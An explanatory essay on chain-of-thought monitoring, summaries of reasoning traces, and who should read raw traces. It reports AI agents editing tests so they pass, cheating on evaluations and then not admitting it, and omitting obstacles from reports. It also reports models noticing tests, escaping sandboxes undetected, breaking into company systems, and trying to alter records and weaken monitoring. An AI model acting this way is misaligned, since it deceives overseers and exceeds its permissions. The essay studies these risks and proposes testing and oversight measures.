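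Its developers tested the program on 13 traces in which people had marked the errors sentence by sentence. It found 80% of the errors, but only 31% of its flags were correct. GPT-5 with a simple prompt found 66% of the errors, and 43% of its flags were correct. The developers chose to favor recall because they thought, reasonably, that dismissing a false alarm is easier than searching a whole trace for an unflagged error. Of the false alarms, 44% came in chains, where the program misjudged an early step and then flagged the steps that depended on it.

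The map can help readers find where an error occurred. One user, a mathematics student, started at the answer to a 97-step calculation and followed the red lines back to a subtraction where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there. Sixteen people who tried the program rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for finding where errors occurred. But they had no other tool or plain text to compare it with, so the study can't show how much the program improved their accuracy.

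ReasonDiag would probably miss the edited test. The agent's sentence "I'll change the expected value so that it passes" is a plan, and the program skips sentences that contain only plans or comments because they make no claim to check. In the 13 traces, that left 1,171 of 2,030 sentences to check. Checking the plan wouldn't help either, because the sentence is neither false nor illogical. An overseer would need a different critic to look for forbidden actions.

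### A plain version beside the original

Sometimes the reader has the right passage but can't understand it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores legibility separately from coverage, which is whether the trace contains every reasoning step needed to reach the answer. A complete trace in a language the user can't read gets the lowest score for legibility but can get the highest for coverage. The user needs a translation of such a trace, and a summary would only remove steps from it.

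A summarizer could select a few passages and print a plain version beside each one, since translating all 30,000 tokens would save no reading time. *Traceable Text* similarly puts "an abnormal heart sound" next to a line of cardiologists' abbreviations. But the readers who most need the plain version are the least able to check it. One summary turned "rhinopharyngitis" into "sore throat and cough", and it took a medical expert to notice that the illness doesn't always cause both. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) considers translating entire chains of thought that people can't read, and treats checking the translation's faithfulness as an unsolved problem.

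### Planting errors to see which survive

Counting how many known problems survive a summarizer, as suggested earlier for providers, requires traces with known problems. A tester can create them by planting errors. The test has three steps:

1. Take traces of ordinary work and insert into each one a passage that reveals a problem, adjusting the later text to fit.
2. Run the usual summarizer on both the altered and the original versions.
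3. Have someone who doesn't know which version is which record the problems that each summary reports.

The altered traces show how often the summary mentions the planted error. The original traces are needed to show how often the summarizer reports a problem that isn't there, because a summarizer that always wrote "the agent edited a test" would get a perfect score on the altered traces alone.

*Summary of a Haystack* (2024) used a similar method to test summaries of large collections of documents. Its developers generated the documents, so they knew which facts each one contained. A summary received 100 points for covering a fact fully, 50 for covering it partly and none for leaving it out. The developers multiplied these points by a score for citing the right documents, so a summary that reported a fact but cited only the wrong documents got nothing for it. The same rule would test localization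 as well as detection if it were applied to planted errors.

If 300 independent trials produce no losses, the true loss rate p could still be above zero. The highest rate compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the one that would produce 300 survivals in a row only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

The loss rate is therefore probably no higher than about 1%. With no losses in 30 trials, that limit would be 9.5%, and with none in 3,000 it would be 0.1%. A single loss in 300 trials would raise the limit from 1% to 1.6%.

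This holds only if the trials are independent. Planting thirty errors in each of ten traces does not give 300 independent trials, because a summarizer that misreads one trace could omit all thirty of its errors. Planting the same sentence in 300 traces would mostly measure how well the summarizer handles that sentence.

The result also applies only to errors like the planted ones. A planted sentence may stand out from the text around it, which would make a summary more likely to keep it than a real one. An agent might describe its edit as "aligned the fixture with current behavior", and 300 successes with blunter wording would be weak evidence that a summary would keep that sentence. The planted errors should also vary in position. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026) found that summaries of conversations mostly leave out turns from the middle, so a test with all its errors at the end would make summaries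 look more reliable than they are.

The errors planted in the test should mainly be ones that matter, because a good summarizer could reasonably leave out harmless ones. Copying the errors that models naturally make would fill the test with harmless errors, like most of those that Yeadon and colleagues found in physics solutions with correct answers.

Some trials should remove a step instead of adding one. According to Park and colleagues, readers may accept a missing step because they assume it was too obvious to mention. A tester could delete the agent's check of last year's invoices and see whether the summary lists the check as missing, lists it as done, or omits it.

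Planted cases would also fix the problem with recall in Anthropic's system, because the testers would know which interactions were harmful without relying on a summary. They could plant 300 harmful interactions among the records of ordinary users and count how many were still visible after each level of summary. If 297 were visible after the first level and 240 after the second, they would know that the usage summaries needed the most work.

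The billing company can't run the whole test itself, because it can't insert a sentence into the hidden reasoning that its provider summarizes. But it controls its own weekly report, so it could add ten invented sessions with edited tests to the 4,000 real ones each week, for 300 trials after 30 weeks. It could also record how many of the edits its reviewer noticed.

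## Should raw reasoning stay available to monitors?

Most ways of checking a summary require somebody to have the raw trace, which the billing company never receives. The argument for keeping raw traces and opening them to monitors rests on four claims:

1. Raw traces contain evidence of misbehavior that answers and actions don't.
2. Summaries lose some of this evidence.
3. Some reader can use the originals at an acceptable cost.
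4. Monitors can have access without the traces becoming public.

The claim about summaries is the least controversial, since summarizers tend to drop hedges and failed attempts, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic give no error rates for theirs. A provider could improve its summaries, but it would have to keep the raw traces to check whether they had improved. The other claims face more serious objections, some based on the developers' own test results in 2026.

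### Evidence that only the reasoning contains

Several recent examples come from GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. AISI gave the model simulated cybersecurity work with a limited scope and watched for attacks on outsiders. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*, Astra completed a simulated supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%. Astra had often recognized the limits of its task in its reasoning and then gone beyond them. A log of its commands would show the attack but not whether the model had misunderstood its instructions, which an engineer trying to prevent the next attack would want to know. (The instructions did matter. When AISI told Astra that anything not listed was out of scope, the behavior became much less common.)

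Reasoning can also reveal that a model suspects it is being tested. In one pre-release test by AISI, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of runs, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese press account of AISI's December 2026 report. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports that OpenAI looked for the same suspicion in six models. They wrote it down in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in only 4.6% to 23.5% of the real sessions OpenAI examined from its coding agent, Codex. A summarizer looking for key ideas might well omit such a remark because it has nothing to do with the task. An evaluator who read only the summary could then mistake good behavior during a test for good behavior in general.

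Monitors can't rely on an agent's final report to supply what a summary of its reasoning leaves out. Two later OpenAI models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra "to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", according to their system card (the developer's description of how it tested them), which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. An agent may omit an obstacle such as a failing test whose cause it can't find, but its raw reasoning may still mention it.

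But the trace may not mention it either. In 2025, Anthropic gave two models hints about test questions. Exame reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. These figures may make the traces look less faithful than they were, because Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps without being named. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the test because they didn't mention a hint counted as faithful under other measures.

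Tests in which agents cheat show more directly what an overseer would find. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). The models often didn't reason about the cheating in their chains of thought, and some wrote almost nothing at the step AISI flagged. When AISI asked them about it, fewer than half of their answers both named what they had done and called it wrong. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some.

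Korbak and colleagues distinguish between a model's need to write its reasoning down and its tendency to do so. A model needs to write its reasoning down when a task takes more consecutive steps than it can carry out internally. Changing the expected value in a test doesn't take many steps, so an agent that writes "I'll change the expected value so that it passes" is probably writing that out of habit. Training could remove the habit without making the agent any worse at editing tests.

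### How monitorability declined in 2026

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports "a substantial decrease" in chain-of-thought monitorability compared with previous models. Tomek Korbak, lead author of the 2025 paper on monitorability and by then at OpenAI, wrote that chain-of-thought monitoring "has no good substitute now", according to the technology site The Stack.

*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, also collects statements from other developers. Google DeepMind found Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than its past models, though it still considers the reasoning legible and informative. Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models, the Mythos class.

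| What researchers measured | Earlier models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions to change their written reasoning, in traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens | GPT-5.5 Thinking: 1.7%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 16.1% | GPT-6 Astra: 60.9% |
| Hardest mathematics problems solved without written reasoning, by the time a strong student would need | About 6 minutes at most | GPT-6 Astra: about 40 minutes |
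| Attempts to leave a simulated sandbox that succeeded without an alarm | Under 15% | Claude Mythos 5.2: 45%; a model codenamed DERWENT: 32% |

The percentages in the first row come from OpenAI's system card, as reported by Financial Express, and the other figures from AISI's December report, as reported by 凤凰网. AISI hasn't disclosed which company developed DERWENT.

OpenAI calls the ability in the first row controllability. In its test, a model might have to solve a problem without using certain words in its reasoning. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an earlier study in which 13 models scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Astra's score is about four times the highest of those, though the comparison is rough because controllability can vary with the length of the trace.

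The change is uneven across models. Claude Mythos 5.1 controlled its reasoning only slightly better than Claude Mythos Preview, and Gemini 4 Argon did no better than Gemini 3.1 Pro after Google adjusted for length. AISI also found that recent models still struggle to keep specified content out of reasoning tens of thousands of words long. The longest traces, which take people the most time to read, may therefore be the hardest for a model to censor.

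Other researchers have tested what Astra can do without a chain of thought. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* considers tasks that Astra gets right half the time this way and estimates how long they would take a person. The answer is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour. The range is this wide because Astra solved nearly all of the available tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models could pass 7 minutes by 2028.

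AISI's sandbox monitor checked the model's actions but not its reasoning, so the 45% undetected escape rate doesn't show that chain-of-thought monitoring failed. If anything, it is a reason to let monitors read more than the actions. The rate also excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos 5.2 refused to try to escape. Across all runs, the model escaped undetected in about 16%. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, in the weakest of its simulated sandboxes. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

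A model with more control over its reasoning isn't necessarily using it to deceive anyone. According to the Russian business magazine Инк, models with more control were not always better at evading OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI calls controllability and unwritten reasoning imperfect proxies for monitorability. It found that models reason better without writing when they have learned to predict ordinary text more accurately, and that some architectural changes also help. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models can increase controllability. Since developers want most of these changes for other reasons, the decline in monitorability may be hard to reverse.

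### Whether weaker traces are worth less

A trace is less useful to an overseer if the model can misbehave without writing about it. An agent that can solve a forty-minute mathematics problem internally can also decide internally to edit a test. OpenAI found that some of Astra's successful simulated attacks contained only tool calls and no reasoning tokens. In those cases, a raw trace would contain no more evidence than a summary.

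Still, someone with access would at least know that the trace was empty, which an empty summary field wouldn't establish.

The decline also makes it more important that somebody keeps reading the original reasoning, because summaries could hide how unreadable it has become. A summarizer can write clear English even when the reasoning it receives is barely readable. Davies and Bearman describe an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents that printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from their reasoning, presumably because readers would have struggled with the excerpts alone. A customer who received only the interpretations might not notice if the reasoning became twice as hard to follow over the next year, since the interpretations could stay just as clear.

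Reading many traces can partly make up for weaker evidence in each. Suppose an agent tries to keep its intent out of its reasoning in ten separate sessions and succeeds with probability 0.609 each time, the rate at which Astra followed OpenAI's instructions. If the attempts are independent, it succeeds in all ten less than 1% of the time:

0.609¹⁰ ≈ 0.007

A monitor that read all ten traces would almost always have a slip to find. This estimate is optimistic, because avoiding a few words on request is a different task from hiding a plan, and an agent that knows how to hide its intent in one session may do so in all of them. Still, a monitor that reads one session in ten benefits much less from an agent's slips.

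AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for misbehavior that is hard to hide or takes long reasoning to carry out. Raw traces therefore still have an important use, but a harmless-looking trace isn't strong evidence that the agent behaved well.

### When reasoning misleads the monitor

Giving a monitor an AI's full reasoning can make it miss more violations. In one simulated security test, GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of GPT-6 Astra's work. It missed 19% of the records that contained a violation when it read only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full reasoning.

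Exame, which reports these figures, notes that OpenAI gave neither the number of records nor an explanation. The agent's reasoning may have contained a plausible excuse. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) describes this danger. AISI warns that models from one family may share blind spots, so the same excuses could mislead both the agent and the monitor. Shared blind spots wouldn't by themselves explain the increase, since the same model did the monitoring in both cases.

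The result is a good reason not to rely on a single verdict from a monitor that sees the actions and the reasoning together. A developer could have the monitor judge the actions alone, then judge them again with the reasoning, and send the case to a reviewer if either verdict raised an alarm. On the records in this test, that arrangement would miss no more than the 19% of violations that the monitor missed when it saw only the actions. It might miss fewer, if the reasoning revealed some violations that the actions didn't. It would cost more and produce more false alarms, but the developer could still use the reasoning to catch violations, and an excuse in the reasoning couldn't override an alarm based on the actions alone.

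### Keeping the reasoning and reading it

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's internal agents broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and to OpenAI itself. *Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) describes this as a conspiracy that lasted several days. According to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI later said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the agents if it had been running.

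METR studied the agents' reasoning after the attack, but OpenAI's monitor wasn't reading it while the attack was happening. Stored reasoning can help investigators explain an attack, but stopping one requires a monitor that reads the reasoning in time and can interrupt the agent.

OpenAI's statement deserves some caution because the company is judging its own system under conditions that didn't occur. METR later tested the company's internal monitoring and found weaknesses in its coverage. A monitor misses any misbehavior in sessions it doesn't read, even if it catches 95% of the misbehavior in the rest.

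In a similar case, AISI reported in August 2026 that agents in one of its own cybersecurity evaluations had taken sustained action against real people. AISI paused its riskiest evaluations. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) lists real-time monitoring among the changes AISI made before resuming them.

Storing raw reasoning costs far less than having a monitor read it. At about four characters per token, the billing company's 120 million tokens a week come to roughly 480 megabytes of text, or 25 gigabytes a year. Cloud companies typically charge less than a dollar a month to store that much. Having a monitor read it all would cost $1,200 a week at the price assumed earlier, or 30 cents a session. That is reasonable for an agent that can edit a billing program, but probably not for a chat about dinner recipes. A developer could monitor every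 trace from agents with dangerous permissions and a sample of the rest, and keep all of them for a while in case a problem is discovered later.

Keeping reasoning easy to monitor may cost more than reading it. Инк reports OpenAI's finding that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model is easier to monitor but uses more computing power. For a company that answers millions of requests, that extra computing could cost much more than running the monitor.

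Stored reasoning also needs protection from the agents that wrote it. OpenAI reported that its agents had tried to alter records of their own work and weaken monitoring of internal tasks. The agents' reasoning remained transparent in those cases, according to 凤凰网, and METR found no evidence that any agent had successfully tampered with it.

### Who should be able to read it

Developers have good reasons not to give everyone raw traces, but these reasons don't apply equally to every reader. The table gives a rough judgment of how serious each concern is.

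| Reader | Copying by competitors | Hazardous content | Privacy | Pressure to make reasoning look good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's monitors | None | Low | Moderate | Low, unless the developer trains on their verdicts |
| Qualified outside evaluators | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Low for tests, higher for customers' sessions | Low |
| Business customers | High | High | Low for their own sessions | Moderate |
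| The public | High | High | High | High |

Competitors can train their own models on another model's reasoning, a practice called distillation. The concern is realistic, because the small models in the study by Bhambri and colleagues did learn from DeepSeek-R1's raw traces. A customer with 4,000 sessions a week could collect a lot of training material. OpenAI strengthened its protections against distillation when it released GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers of that model are unlikely to get raw traces soon. Monitors run by the developer don't add to this risk, because the traces can stay on its servers.

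Showing users raw traces can give them dangerous information that the model worked through but left out of its answer. But an evaluator who wants to know how dangerous a model could be has a good reason to read the traces. Davies and Bearman quote Google DeepMind as saying it might grant access to raw traces to "bound latent capabilities", meaning to establish the limits of what a model could do, even if its answers don't reveal them.

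Privacy matters most when someone other than the customer reads the customer's sessions. An agent that works on invoices may copy names and bank details into its reasoning. The provider already processes this information to run the model, but storing it longer gives thieves more to steal. A monitor could read each reasoning trace while the agent works and keep only its verdict. Investigators would then have no trace to examine if the monitor missed something. Outside evaluators can avoid most of the privacy problem by writing their own test tasks.

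Some outside evaluators already have access to raw reasoning. In a pilot assessment of frontier risks, developers shared internal models and their raw chains of thought with METR under agreed terms. AISI has also processed raw reasoning from OpenAI's models, but Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked it to use only OpenAI models for this, presumably to keep the reasoning from competitors whose models AISI might have used as monitors. AISI says the restriction made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. It also kept AISI from using a monitor from another model family to look for shared blind spots.

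Among those without access to raw reasoning, business customers have the strongest case for getting it. The billing company is responsible for the program its agent edited, and it can't rely on the provider to report every edited test. It also has less reason to worry about privacy, since most of the data in its sessions is its own. But a provider can't vet thousands of customers as carefully as it can vet METR, and a dishonest customer could sell the reasoning it received.

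Providers could give customers some of the benefit of raw reasoning without handing over the traces. A customer could ask, for example, whether the agent changed any tests. The provider could then run a monitor on the raw reasoning and return a verdict with the few lines that support it. The provider would need to limit the questions, because a competitor could otherwise piece together a full trace a few lines at a time.

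Customers could also use the encrypted copies they already store to investigate an incident. After discovering the edited test, the billing company could send the encrypted reasoning from that session back to the provider, who would decrypt it for an independent evaluator. The evaluator would tell the company what the agent had written about the test. This would work only if the company had kept the encrypted copy and the provider had kept the key. It would help only with incidents the customer already knows about, while the question service could also find new ones.

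### Why hiding traces from users may protect them

Giving users only a summary could also be safer. If users could read the raw trace, they would post its strangest and most embarrassing lines, and the developer's lawyers might reasonably ask for fewer such lines. The easiest fix would be to train the model to write more presentable reasoning. That could teach the model to hide its intent while it continues to misbehave, as training against a monitor can.

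A summary lets the developer change what users read without changing how the model reasons. Users lose information, but the developer's staff and monitors can still read the raw reasoning.

The *Issue Brief* on monitorability (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, declines to recommend public disclosure of reasoning traces so that developers don't face pressure "to 'sanitize' or 'curate' thoughts for public consumption". The Forum's members also benefit commercially from keeping traces private. But Korbak and colleagues, who include academics and independent researchers, had the same worry when they declined to recommend for or against showing traces to users.

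Training can influence a model's reasoning indirectly. If the people who rate a model's answers also see its reasoning, their ratings may favor models whose reasoning looks good, even if nobody scores the reasoning itself. Monitoring can have a similar effect. When a monitor finds a way that models cheat in training, developers fix the flaw and train again. Over many rounds, they might end up selecting models whose cheating the monitor doesn't notice. Private access to reasoning therefore also carries risk, and a developer should be careful how it uses a monitor's findings, particularly in further training.

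It is hard to say how much protection summaries have provided. OpenAI has hidden its hosted models' raw reasoning from users since o1, but the models' monitorability still fell. OpenAI didn't study public display as a possible cause of the decline. The traces might have become even less informative if users had been reading them. DeepSeek and Qwen show users raw traces, so researchers could check whether their models' reasoning has become more presentable over successive versions. They would need to separate the effect of publicity from other changes between versions.

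This argument supports withholding traces from the public, and perhaps from ordinary customers, but it gives developers little reason to withhold them from METR or AISI. Staff at these organizations are unlikely to post a model's odd remarks for amusement, and they can agree to publish findings without the traces.

### Proposals, precedents and the EU code

Korbak and colleagues ask developers to measure monitorability, publish the results in system cards, and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, co-wrote the paper. OpenAI published the decline in Astra's monitorability and then released the model.

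The Frontier Model Forum wants similar evaluations. It also advises developers to avoid training chains of thought to "look nice" and to prefer architectures that need written reasoning for long tasks, other things being equal. These norms are sensible, but "other things being equal" leaves developers free to accept a less monitorable model if it is more capable or cheaper to run.

For *Loss of Oversight*, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts from developers, government, nonprofits and universities. They concluded that the foundations of current oversight are likely to erode unless someone intervenes. They ask developers to report changes that affect oversight and to design systems that preserve the means of oversight. By December 2026, Taylor and colleagues had reported that many of the properties that monitorability depends on had weakened, "some faster than we anticipated".

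Davies and Bearman make the most specific proposal on access, recommending that developers give qualified third parties raw traces through an API, on clearly stated terms. These third parties would include government bodies, accredited researchers, independent verification organizations and evaluators who work inside the developer. Davies and Bearman also recommend access to relevant architectural details, because a model could keep producing a readable chain of thought after it no longer needed one. Press reports suggested that Astra repeats some of its internal processing in a loop, which would let it do more reasoning without writing it out. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed this.

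Under one proposal, developers would disclose five things: what access third parties have to the reasoning, how readable it is, how faithful it is, how often harmful behavior gets past the monitor, and how much reading the reasoning improves monitoring over watching actions alone. Outsiders need the reasoning traces to verify any of these results. In an audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, all three received full marks only for disclosing the improvement over monitoring actions, and partial marks for third-party access and architecture.

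Davies and Bearman accept that disclosure doesn't prevent monitorability from declining. The criticism that followed Astra's system card shows that such a decline can harm a developer's reputation, but the criticism came too late to affect the decision to release the model. Disclosure could still help if it came before a release or if a regulator could act on it.

Davies and Bearman describe two other proposals that focus more on how developers design their models. Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues want externally verified reports of "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan would require developers that move away from chains of thought to show that monitorability hasn't suffered. Either proposal could reveal a decline in the value of raw traces before a monitor misses something serious.

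Developers can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter, published in July 2025, already commits signatories to giving an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable models after release, including their chains of thought where available. The commitment doesn't apply to models that are similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already gone through the process.

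The commitment covers evaluators, so it wouldn't entitle the billing company to its agent's raw reasoning. A summary is a poor substitute because the commitment refers to the chain of thought itself. Since it concerns access after release, developers still decide whether their own monitors read the reasoning while an agent is working, which is when OpenAI's monitor could have made a difference at Hugging Face.
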